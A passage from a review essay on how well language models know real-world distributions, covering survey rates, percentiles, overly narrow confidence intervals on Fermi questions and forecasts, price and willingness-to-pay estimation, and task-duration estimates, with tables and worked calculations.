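Even a mild collapse toward the more common answer sharply lowers the score. Suppose that 30% of every group has some condition and a model has learned this. If the log odds it gives are twice as large as they should be, its answer becomes 15.5% and its score falls to 28. If they are three times as large, its answer becomes 7.3%, which is further from the truth than an even split, so it scores 0. A model that always picks the more common answer also scores 0, however accurately it has learned the true percentages.

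Collapse may not be the whole explanation. In every family that Plečko and colleagues compared on the tasks with several conditions, the tuned model did at least as well as its base version. It should have done worse, since further training is a major cause of collapse. The comparison is not decisive, because a base model may lose points by handling multiple-choice questions badly.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's behaviour, supports the view that the answers depend on how the models are asked. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when they simulated individual people. Models specially trained to imitate human behaviour were the exceptions. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people and last at stating the distribution.

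The best score nearly doubles when the question is about a probability. Even this method probably understates models' knowledge, because it keeps only the most likely range and discards the rest of the model's probabilities. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues found on their own tasks that the average over all of a model's possible answers was more accurate than its single most likely answer.

The scoring also makes some small errors look like total ignorance. If the true rate is 25% in every group, a model that is always 5 percentage points off scores 80. If the true rate is 5% or 45%, the same error scores 0, because a constant answer of 0% or 50% is just as close. This may explain why GPT-4.1, which had scored 0 on 11 tasks, still scored 0 on all of them when it could search the web. Eight of the 11 were about marijuana use and two were about health insurance. Most Americans have health insurance,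 so a constant answer of 100% is hard to beat there, and a constant answer of 50% is hard to beat wherever about half of people have tried marijuana.

The comparison with the national rate is stronger evidence against the models, because it applies to the better way of asking and to stronger models. But the national rate is taken directly from the surveys, so it already contains real knowledge. A model might reproduce exactly how diabetes rises with age and still do worse than the national rate because its estimate for every group is several points too high. Splitting the distance into an error in the overall rate and an error in the differences between groups would show which kind of knowledge the models lack.

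Plečko and colleagues also tried to teach two small models the distributions by training them on 2,500 short stories about invented people whose characteristics matched a survey. The models did not improve consistently. Small models seem to learn percentages inefficiently from stories about individuals, at least when there are so few stories.

Another test seems to contradict the benchmark. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models generate survey data for Colorado and Mississippi. The results differed from real data by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.022 to 0.046, where 0 means identical distributions. Both models correctly showed people in Colorado as healthier than people in Mississippi, but they greatly underestimated how many people had no health insurance.

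The low divergences make the errors look smaller than they are. If 30% of real people and 47% of invented people answer yes to a question, the divergence is only 0.022 bits. The same answer would score 15 out of 100 on the scale that Plečko and colleagues use. The two studies could therefore give opposite impressions of similar errors.

### Percentiles and the shape of real distributions

An earlier paper, *What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to measuring the shape of a distribution. It asked models where a value falls within a real population, such as the percentile of a US household with an income of $70,000. Answering requires knowing how household incomes vary, not just their average.

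Four of the 12 distributions came from 100,000 users of Fitbit activity trackers (steps, resting heart rate, sleep and exercise), four from US census data (income, rent, and electricity and water costs) and four from weather stations (temperature, rain, wind and humidity). For each distribution, the researchers picked the values at 11 percentiles from the 1st to the 99th and asked about each value 10 times. The table shows the average error in percentile points, first with a prompt that described only the data's source, then with one that also included the true mean and standard deviation and an instruction to assume a Gaussian.

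| Model | Health | Finance | Climate | Health, with mean and SD | Finance, with mean and SD | Climate, with mean and SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.9 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.3 | 20.4 | 25.7 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Always answering "50th percentile" would give an average error of 27 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did only slightly better than that on the weather. GPT-4 Turbo estimated Americans' activity levels well. All these models are now old, so current models can do at least this well.

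The average error alone doesn't show what kind of mistake a model is making. Suppose the true distribution is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, and a model describes it as a Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation. Only the shape is wrong, and the error is about 12 points on these 11 percentiles. If the true distribution is Gaussian and the model's centre is off by half a standard deviation, the error is about 13 points.

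The second set of prompts helps separate the two, because supplying the mean and standard deviation removes errors of location and spread. Doing so cut the average error in every field for all four models, often by more than half. Most of the original error therefore seems to have come from wrong parameters, although the Gaussian assumption also makes the arithmetic easier.

For household income, however, Gemini 1.0 Ultra did worse with the Gaussian assumption than without it. Incomes have a long upper tail that a Gaussian lacks, so the model must have contained some information about the distribution's shape that the instruction kept it from using. Giving the model three example values with their percentiles generally worked better than the Gaussian assumption.

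Paruchuri and colleagues also asked models a separate set of questions about purely mathematical distributions, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Even then, models often gave percentiles that were too high for power laws, which have long tails, and so underestimated how common extreme values are. If a model made the same mistake about incomes and placed a household at the 99th percentile instead of the 95th, its answer would imply that one household in 100 earns more, when one in 20 does.

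## Order-of-magnitude estimates and intervals that are too narrow

Knowing a quantity to the nearest power of ten is often enough, such as whether a dog weighs about 10 kilograms or 100. Researchers were testing language models for this kind of knowledge before ChatGPT existed.

### Masses, lengths and prices in word representations

A language model represents each word or sentence as a long list of numbers. Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, took these lists from early models such as BERT and ELMo for sentences like "The dog is heavy". They trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the dog's mass from the list as a distribution over 12 orders of magnitude. The true distributions came from Distributions over Quantities, a dataset of how often web pages give particular masses, lengths and prices for each of more than 350,000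 words.

The table shows how often the most likely order of magnitude was right.

| | Same guess for every object | Best probe | Random draws from the dataset's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24% | 43% | 57% |
| Mass | 15% | 36% | 54% |
| Price | 24% | 37% | 48% |

Probes trained on each object's whole distribution did much better than probes trained only on its median, which rarely beat the constant guess. But the dataset records what people write, and it mixes different meanings of a word. For example, the lengths for "runner" have two peaks, one for strips of cloth and one for races. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when answering a question.

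*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used probes on a model's internal activations to predict how widely its answers would vary across repeated samples. The predicted 50%, 90% and 95% intervals contained about the right share of the samples. The activations therefore contain information about the spread of the model's answers, although the answers may still be far from the truth.

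### Fermi questions

A Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is answered with a rough estimate built from simple assumptions. One example is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth if all humans together weigh a trillion pounds. The official answer is 10^11. Epstein and colleagues collected 1,000 such questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, for a benchmark called FermiEval. They used half the questions to fit corrections and the other half for testing.

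Epstein and colleagues let the model reason briefly, then asked it for two whole numbers, L and U, such that it was 90% confident that the answer lay between 10^L and 10^U. They repeated this at 95%, 99% and 99.8%. Their main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI, all far behind current models.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a requested confidence level of 90%, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%.

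Many of the misses were large. GPT-4o-mini's average Winkler score at the 99% level was 237.6. The score increases with the interval's width and adds 200 points for each power of ten by which the true answer falls outside the interval. Since 36% of the answers fell outside, they must have been outside by about three powers of ten on average, a factor of roughly 1,000. A few enormous misses may account for much of this, because the true answers range from 10^−100 to 10^100.

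### Too narrow, or missing the tails?

If the model's distribution is Gaussian, GPT-4o-mini's results do not fit the simplest explanation, a spread error, in which the distribution has the right shape but is too narrow. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre, and it would cover 63% of the answers if the model's standard deviation were 0.545 times the right size. A 99% interval is 57% wider, so it would then cover 84%. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals covered 64%, and the sampling error with 500 questions is only about 2 percentage points.

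Long-tailed errors don't explain the gap either. Even if the errors followed a Cauchy distribution, which has such long tails that its variance isn't finite, making the intervals 57% wider would raise coverage from 63% to 75%. The intervals evidently didn't widen as they should have.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel". They suppose that the model has inferred a full distribution for the answer, but on each query perceives only a random slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, an interval meant to have confidence 1 − α really contains

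coverage = β × (1 − α)

Coverage can therefore never exceed β, whatever level the prompt requests. This is a shape error, because the slice lacks the full distribution's tails.

A rival explanation is that the model gives the same range of plausible values whatever confidence level is requested. The table compares the three explanations and includes 50% intervals, which Epstein and colleagues did not test.

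| Requested level | Gaussian that is too narrow | Slice with β of about 65% | Level ignored | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 32% | 62% | not tested |
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| 95% | 71% | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 84% | 64% | 62% | 64% |

GPT-4o-mini's results fit the last two explanations about equally well, because their predictions differ by only a few points at high confidence levels. At 50% they differ by 30 points, so a single run with 50% intervals would distinguish between them. Researchers could also ask each question repeatedly. The intervals should vary at random under the tunnel hypothesis, while a model that ignores the confidence level could give the same interval every time.

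In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to forecast numbers in the news with 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three models gave wider intervals at higher confidence levels. But the intervals always contained the true value less often than the stated level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

If the intervals came from a Gaussian that was merely too narrow, the shortfall would instead shrink as the requested level rose. A Gaussian that covered 75% at the 90% level would fall short by 17 points at 80%, 15 at 90% and 12 at 95%. A slice with the same coverage at 90% would fall short by 13, 15 and 16 points. The newer models' results therefore suggest that their intervals leave out long tails. The results are also consistent with models that adjust their intervals too little when the requested level changes, so 50% intervals are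 worth testing on these models too.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini gave to different powers of ten when it had to reply with a single whole number. They added up these probabilities, from the most likely reply down, until the total passed the requested level. The interval runs from the smallest of the included replies to the largest.

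Suppose the model assigns probabilities to five exponents of ten: 13 (45%), 12 (30%), 14 (12%), 11 (8%) and 3 (5%). The first four add up to 95%, so the 90% interval runs from 10^11 to 10^14. The 99% interval must also include 3, so it runs from 10^3 to 10^14.

This method raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so GPT-4o-mini's probabilities contained far more uncertainty than the intervals it wrote down. The method also doesn't need questions with known answers. However, one stray reply can make an interval much wider, as in the example. The Winkler score improved at 95% and 99% but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at 90%.

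The two methods also differ in whether the model reasons first. Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models overconfident. For example, once a model has settled on a number of ants per square metre, little uncertainty seems to remain, even though another line of reasoning might have started from a figure 100 times higher. If reasoning does cause overconfidence, part of the improvement may have come from leaving it out.

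### Pooling repeated intervals

If the tunnel hypothesis is right, asking the same question many times can recover the full distribution. A 90% interval then runs from the 5% quantile of all the lower ends to the 95% quantile of all the upper ends.

With a β of 65%, each lower end falls at random between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of those positions is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, so the pooled lower end is at the 5th percentile, as it should be. The same argument works for the upper end and for any β, so pooling doesn't require knowing how large the slice is.

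Epstein and colleagues prove this result but don't report testing it on real models. The result depends on the slices moving at random from one query to the next, and chatbots tend to repeat their answers. If a model gave the same interval every time, the pooled interval would be no wider than a single one.

### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment, a statistical method that doesn't depend on why the intervals are too narrow, was the most successful repair. It uses questions with known answers to find out how much wider the intervals need to be. For each of these calibration questions, one calculates how far the true answer y lies outside the model's interval:

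s = max(L − y, y − U)

This score is negative if the answer is inside. With n calibration questions, one sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one in position

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

and then extends every new interval by that amount at both ends.

Suppose nine calibration questions give scores, in powers of ten, of −2, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4. The six scores of zero or below are for answers that fell inside the model's intervals. For 80% confidence, k is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 2, so each end of a new interval moves out by two powers of ten. An interval from 10^11 to 10^12 for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania would become 10^9 to 10^14, which includes the official answer of 10^13.

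The method works because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score. This requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the ten is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same collection meet this condition, but the guarantee would not hold if someone calibrated a model on biology and then asked it about house prices. Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee applies only on average, so the intervals could contain nearly every answer to easy questions and far fewer answers to hard ones.

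On FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought all three models close to the requested coverage. It reduced the average Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

The adjusted 99% intervals may still be useless. GPT-4o-mini's score at that level was 109.0 after the adjustment. If 1% of answers still fell outside the intervals, this score equals the average width plus twice the average distance of the misses, so at least one of them must be 36 powers of ten or more. Because the method extends every interval by the same amount, a few very bad answers in the calibration set can make the intervals far too wide for questions the model answers accurately.

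Hobor and colleagues avoid this by widening each interval in proportion to its original width, so the model's more confident answers keep narrower intervals. They tested the method on population statistics, where models' 95% intervals had contained the true value at most 44% of the time. Widening the intervals raised coverage close to 95% in most cases. They report that the intervals had to be expanded two to five times, but their formula extends each new interval by that multiple of the old full width on both sides of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide as before.

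They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions per model and subject. That is too few to guarantee 95% coverage, because k would be 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, rounded up to 16, and there are only 15 scores. The minimum is 19 questions for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

### Stronger models

Newer models still give intervals that are too narrow, but the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search a collection of older news articles. Their 90% intervals had the following coverage:

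| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Without a confidence level in the prompt, coverage fell to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a range" will probably get one that is even less likely to contain the true value than a stated 90% interval.

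Coverage was also lower for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show some of this decline, because large outcomes are more likely to be ones that turned out surprisingly high.

Coverage was much lower on the population statistics that Hobor and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, GPT-5.2's 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5%. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage. In the forecasting test, more effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

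Models can also misjudge their uncertainty when they have data to work with. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented datasets to analyse with code. In many tasks, the models had to estimate how much one variable affects another and give a 95% interval. A program had generated the data, so the true effects were known exactly.

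In 60% of the failures in data analysis, the interval missed the true value even though the estimate was within 25% of it. In another 23%, both the interval and the estimate were wrong. Most of the failures therefore came from intervals that were too narrow rather than from poor estimates. In one task, the intervals from all eight leading models missed the true effect in all three attempts, although the estimates were only about 9% off. Intervals missed more often when the datasets contained noisy measurements in place of the real variables. These intervals come from calculations on data, so they are weak evidence about the models' priors, but they show that even very recent models can underestimate how far off a good estimate might be.

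### People's intervals are too narrow as well

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. Moore and Healy call this "overprecision" and give a figure of less than 50% for questions such as the length of the Nile. GPT-4o-mini's 63% on Fermi questions is slightly above the 30% to 60% range, and the best forecasting models did much better. These comparisons are rough because the people and the models answered different questions and the forecasting models could look things up.

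People give intervals that are too narrow even on subjects they know well. McKenzie and colleagues gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. Both groups centred their intervals closer to the true answers on the subject they knew, but also made them narrower, so their coverage was about the same on both subjects. More capable models, however, generally have better coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 far outperformed Claude Haiku 4.5 on population statistics, and newer generations generally beat older ones at forecasting.

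People may give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. McKenzie and colleagues imagine two estimates for a house that sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, although only the wider one contains the price. Language models might have learned the same preference from human writing and ratings, but none of these experiments tested that.

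If GPT-4o-mini ignores the requested confidence level, it also resembles people in this respect. In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people's intervals stayed about equally wide whatever confidence level the instructions called for. When people judged how likely their own 90% intervals were to contain the truth, they sometimes put the chance at 50% or less. A narrow interval can therefore make someone look more confident than they are.

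Judging a range whose width is already fixed may be easier for models too. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, the models chose the centre of each range but not its width. The reasoning models were close to calibrated on average, although the models as a group were badly overconfident about the narrowest range.

Teigen and Jørgensen got wider intervals from people by asking for improbably high and low values, or by asking separately what the quantity was more than and what it was less than. Users could try the same with a chatbot. They could also choose a limit that matters to them, such as $5,000 for a repair, and ask how likely the true value is to exceed it.

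## Prices and what buyers will pay

Prices are harder to describe than lifespans. They can't fall below zero, most are modest while a few are very high, and they cluster on round numbers. They also change, so an estimate that was accurate when a model's training data ended may be wrong today. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people said what they would pay for a week's subscription to various AI models, on a scale from $0 to $10. The mean bid was $2.96, the median was $2.50, and 18.2% of bids were exactly $0. A Gaussian would put some probability on negative bids, and a log-normal distribution can't include the zeros.

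### Inflation as a shift in logarithms

Suppose the prices of a type of product are log-normal, with a median of $100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. Every price then rises 4% a year for three years. This multiplies each price by 1.04³, or 1.125, and adds 0.118 to its logarithm.

In logarithms, the squared Wasserstein distance between the model's price distribution and the new one is 0.014 for location and 0 for both spread and shape, so the two distributions differ only by a shift. In dollars, the terms are about 200 for location, 57 for spread and 0 for shape. The spread differs in dollars because expensive items rise by more dollars than cheap ones. Multiplying all the model's prices by 1.125 corrects both the location and spread errors.

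The effect of the same shift depends on how widely prices vary. When they vary widely, the model's 90% interval runs from $44 to $228 and still contains 89% of the new prices. If the product sells for nearly the same price everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.05, coverage falls to 24%. Outdated knowledge therefore reduces coverage most for products whose prices the model could once predict most precisely.

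The example also suggests a test. If stale prices are the only problem, the ratio of the real price to the model's price should be about the same for every item. If the ratio varies widely, no single correction for inflation will help.

### Which year's prices a model has learned

The year a language model treats as current is generally near the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers this year from the verb tenses a model associates with different years. Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

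Developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are only a rough guide to how far to adjust a model's price estimates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares these dates with tests of what models know. Anthropic gives January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the tests found boundaries in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. A model like this may have learned a mixture of several years' prices.

A model's training data can also include information from after its stated cutoff. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) asked GPT models how fast prices were rising in the UK, without giving them any economic data. The answers of some models with a stated cutoff of September 2021 but later release dates seemed to reflect the 2022 surge in inflation. Inflation then fell quickly, so a model trained on data from the surge may overcorrect when asked to update an old price.

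In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025), the probabilities models gave to different prices for an item correlated above 0.9 with people's. This is a big advance on the rough price information in early models' word representations. However, comparing models with people is a poor way to check whether models' prices are out of date, because people's ideas of what things cost may be just as out of date.

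### House prices

In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 homes in each of four markets. The results below are for prompts that described the home and gave the prices of ten similar or nearby ones, so they measure the model's knowledge and its use of the examples together.

| | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
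|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's average error | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Standard deviation of its errors (points) | 19.3 | 47.8 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| Coverage of its 90% intervals | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Coverage of Llama-3.1-70B's 90% intervals | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |

In the first three markets, the clearest fault is the width of the intervals. If GPT-4o-mini's errors in King County followed a Gaussian centred on zero, its intervals would need to be about 3.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

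In Beijing, the main problem was that the intervals were centered too far from the actual prices. The errors averaged 41.3% in size with a standard deviation of only 11.2 points, so the estimates must have been at least 39.7% too high or too low on average. The intervals were also narrow, about a quarter as wide as those of a conventional statistical model that covered 85% of the prices, so they would probably still have missed too many prices if they had been centered correctly.

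This looks like the uniform shift that outdated prices produce, and those prices probably came from the prompt rather than the models' training data. The Beijing homes sold between 2015 and 2017, years before these language models finished training. Averaging the prices of similar homes gave nearly the same error, 38.1%, which suggests that the examples came from a time when prices were different. Adding a short monthly report on the Beijing market reduced Llama-3.1-70B's error from 40.2% to 33.2%. The models had evidently not adjusted the example prices enough for the date of sale.

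Geerts and colleagues used only one confidence level and didn't report how many prices fell above the intervals and how many below, so their results can't show whether the models underestimate how many homes are extremely expensive.

### Used goods

Second-hand goods are a better test of whether one correction could fix every price. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LLP*, built a pricing system for Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, by further training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on earlier listings. They compared its prices for 72,561 items with the sellers' asking prices. The table converts their average logarithmic error into a factor, where 2 means that the model's price is typically double or half the seller's.

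| Similar listings in the prompt | Typical error factor | Prices within 20% | Root-mean-square ÷ average log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 | 19% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 46% | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 51% | 1.75 |
| 50 | 1.43 | 55% | 1.76 |

The last column helps distinguish a uniform shift in prices from other errors. It would be 1 if every price were wrong by the same factor in the same direction, and 1.25 if the log errors followed a Gaussian centred on zero. The value of 1.39 without any listings means that the errors vary widely from item to item, so general inflation can't be the main cause. Changing prices may still explain some of this variation. Wang and colleagues point out that a used iPhone 16 loses value quickly once the iPhone 17 comes out, which no general price index would capture.

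One similar listing removes most of the typical error but leaves a long tail of very large errors, as the rise to 1.80 shows. This tail is distinct from the tail of expensive items in the market. The finished system overestimates about as often as it underestimates in every category, so it has little location error.

Stronger models did no better with the same 50 listings. GPT-5.2 had a typical error factor of 1.45 and was within 20% for 53% of items. Sellers of similar items ask different prices, so perfect agreement is impossible. Wang and colleagues attribute about 40% of the failures they examined to this variation. Pay also varies between similar jobs, and Renda and colleagues found that models' salary estimates were less accurate than an average of five job listings.

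When Xianyu introduced the system, the share of suggestions within 20% of the seller's final price rose from 40% to 72%. Sellers saw the suggestion before choosing a price, so part of the rise may reflect its influence on them.

### What buyers will pay for cocoa

A seller needs to know how many people would still buy at each price, which depends on the whole distribution of what buyers will pay. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate that distribution, using bids from a real auction in the Philippines. Each participant had a basic cocoa product worth 44 pesos and bid up to 100 pesos extra to swap it for a better one. Under the auction's rules, the best strategy was to bid the most one would actually pay for the swap. The researchers used 100 people's bids for each of six combinations of product and label.

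They got distributions of bids from four models in four ways. In sampling, the model gave one bid per request over many requests. In persona sampling, each request also described a customer, including age, income and taste in chocolate. In batch generation, the model wrote 25 bids in one reply. In description, it listed five likely bids with a probability for each. All the prompts gave the basic price of 44 pesos and the range of bids, so the test can't show whether the models rely on outdated prices.

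If each unit costs the seller c, the expected profit per customer at a price a is

profit = (a − c) × P(a customer will pay at least a)

Baek and colleagues chose the price that maximised expected profit under the model's distribution, then calculated the profit it would earn from the real bidders. The table gives that profit as a share of the highest possible profit, averaged over a range of costs. The language-model results are also averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3. The distance is the average gap in pesos between the model's values and the real bidders' values when both sets are sorted and paired in order.

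| Source of the distribution | Distance from real bids | Profit, costs of 0 to 32 pesos | Profit, costs of 0 to 100 pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 17.3 | 93% | 61% |
| Persona sampling | 17.0 | 94% | 59% |
| Batch generation | 13.0 | 88% | 70% |
| Description | 13.6 | 91% | 71% |
| Evenly spread random values | 20.9 | 72% | 67% |
| 5 real bids | 11.9 | 88% | 70% |
| 10 real bids | 8.5 | 90% | 79% |
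| 20 real bids | 6.2 | 94% | 86% |

At low costs, prices set using persona sampling earned as much profit as prices set using 20 real bids, even though the persona distribution was much further from the truth than one based on five real bids. Baek and colleagues attribute this to round numbers, because both people's and models' bids clustered on multiples of 5. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would pay 64 pesos, but 20 of them would pay no more than that. With a unit cost of 30, a price of 64 earns 34 × 60 = 2,040 pesos and a price of 65 earns only 35 × 40 = 1,400. A distribution with peaks in the right places can therefore be used to find the best price even if the peaks are the wrong size. Some of this advantage could disappear in a shop, because a person who bids a round 20 pesos extra might also pay 21.

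When costs are high, profit depends on the upper tail, the customers who would pay the most. In that case, sampling and persona sampling did worse than random values, which fits the general tendency of repeated single answers to leave out variation. Description preserves more of that variation and did about as well as five real bids.

The personas did not help by predicting individuals' bids. On average, a persona's bid differed from the matching real person's bid by 22.4 pesos, and from a randomly chosen person's bid by 23.1 pesos. Showing the models six real bids made no consistent difference at low costs either.

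Baek and colleagues also asked models to estimate the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand for H&M trousers. If running out costs q per missing item and overstocking costs 1 − q per surplus item, the best stock level is the q quantile of demand. Stocking by the models' distributions was no better on average than stocking by the pooled demand for all 300 products, although it avoided some of the worst decisions.

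The same lopsided penalty can train a model to estimate quantiles. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the part of the model that predicts the next word with one that predicts several quantiles of the price. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for every dollar the estimate is below the real price and 0.1 for every dollar it is above. The average penalty is lowest when 10% of prices are above the estimate.

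### Demand at different prices

In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) had GPT-5-mini play 50 types of H&M customer. They gave the model a photo, a description and a list of prices for each pair of trousers, and it estimated the probability that the customer would buy them at each price. In one example, it gave a regular buyer of trousers a 95% probability of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64% probability at $19.99.

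Most people who see a product don't buy it, so Huang and Wang fit the answers to real sales. They estimate how common each type of customer is, add a group that never buys, and correct the probabilities with two numbers:

corrected log odds = a + b × (model's log odds)

Here a corrects the location and b the spread. The correction keeps the ranking of the answers but can change which price brings in the most revenue. At the model's original probabilities, $19.99 brings in more per customer than $11.99 ($12.79 against $11.39). With a hypothetical a of −4 and b of 1, the probabilities become 3% at $19.99 and 26% at $11.99, and the lower price brings in about five times as much.

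Huang and Wang fitted the system to 60 products and tested it on 40 others. Its CRPS for daily sales was 1.00 without the correction and 0.94 with it, compared with 0.99 for a conventional model that used numerical summaries of the same photos and text. Even the corrected forecasts were far from calibrated. For at least one quantile of the forecast, the share of sales figures below it differed from the intended share by 30 percentage points.

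In a simulation, the system chose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue using only about 73 sales records, fewer than three per product. Huang and Wang generated both the sales and the best prices with their own corrected model, so the result shows how quickly the method can learn when its assumptions hold. Pricing for real customers may require much more data.

### Common choices settle before rare ones

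A seller without sales records might hope to get a reliable distribution of buyers' preferences by asking a model many times. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 2026) tested how quickly the answers settle. They asked nine open models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports, repeating each request up to 20 times. They ran similar tests with restaurants and household products.

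Answers for the most likely airports settled within a few requests, while those for the rare ones kept changing. After the fifth request, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive answers was about 0.06 for the top five airports and 0.13 for the rest. Part of this gap is inevitable, because small probabilities vary more in relative terms. But the variation among the less likely airports still matters, because they held 37% to 40% of the probability.

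Models that gave stable answers still disagreed with each other. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters named the same most likely destination for only 30% of the traveller types, and their top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.12, where 1 means identical. At least one of the two must be wrong about most travellers, however consistently it answers. Huang and colleagues did not compare any of the models with real choices, so their results don't show which is closer to the truth. A few real sales or bids would be more informative than another hundred answers from the same model.

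## How long tasks take people and how long they take the model

Someone who asks a language model how long a job will take may mean the time a person would need or the time the model will need. People record their working times in project plans, recipes and invoices, so a model can learn about them from text, as it can about lifespans and reigns. The model's own working time is much harder to learn. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 seconds on a home computer or 8 seconds over the internet. The model can't tell from the question which of these applies, and most of its training text was written before it existed.

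### Estimating how long people take

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an experienced engineer would need for each of 500 software problems. Each prompt contained the problem and some reference points for short and long jobs. Human annotators had already sorted the problems into four groups by estimated time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely differed between the longer groups. Because the annotators' groups are also estimates, this test compares the models with human judgement rather than with measured times.

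Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, includes measured solution times. The same two models put these puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently gave times that were too long. Part of the gap may arise because the models were asked for an expert's time, while the competitions recorded the first solver's. For example, if 100 teams attempt a puzzle and their times are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, the fastest team needs about 29% of the median time. A correct estimate for a typical team would then look about 3.5 times too long.

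Liu and colleagues' own method estimates how long a task takes people based on which AI models can solve it, without using the task's description. On Cybench, its estimates were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the puzzles.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* makes a larger comparison with measured times, using 1,000 software tasks for which developers had estimated the hours beforehand and then tracked them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its estimates from only each task's title and description. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and actual times was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, who knew the code and had seen similar tasks before. The rank correlations were closer, at 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high overall.

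Ten examples with their true durations raised the logarithmic correlation to 0.48 but lowered the rank correlation to 0.39. A constant error doesn't affect either correlation, so these figures don't show whether the examples brought the estimates down to the right level.

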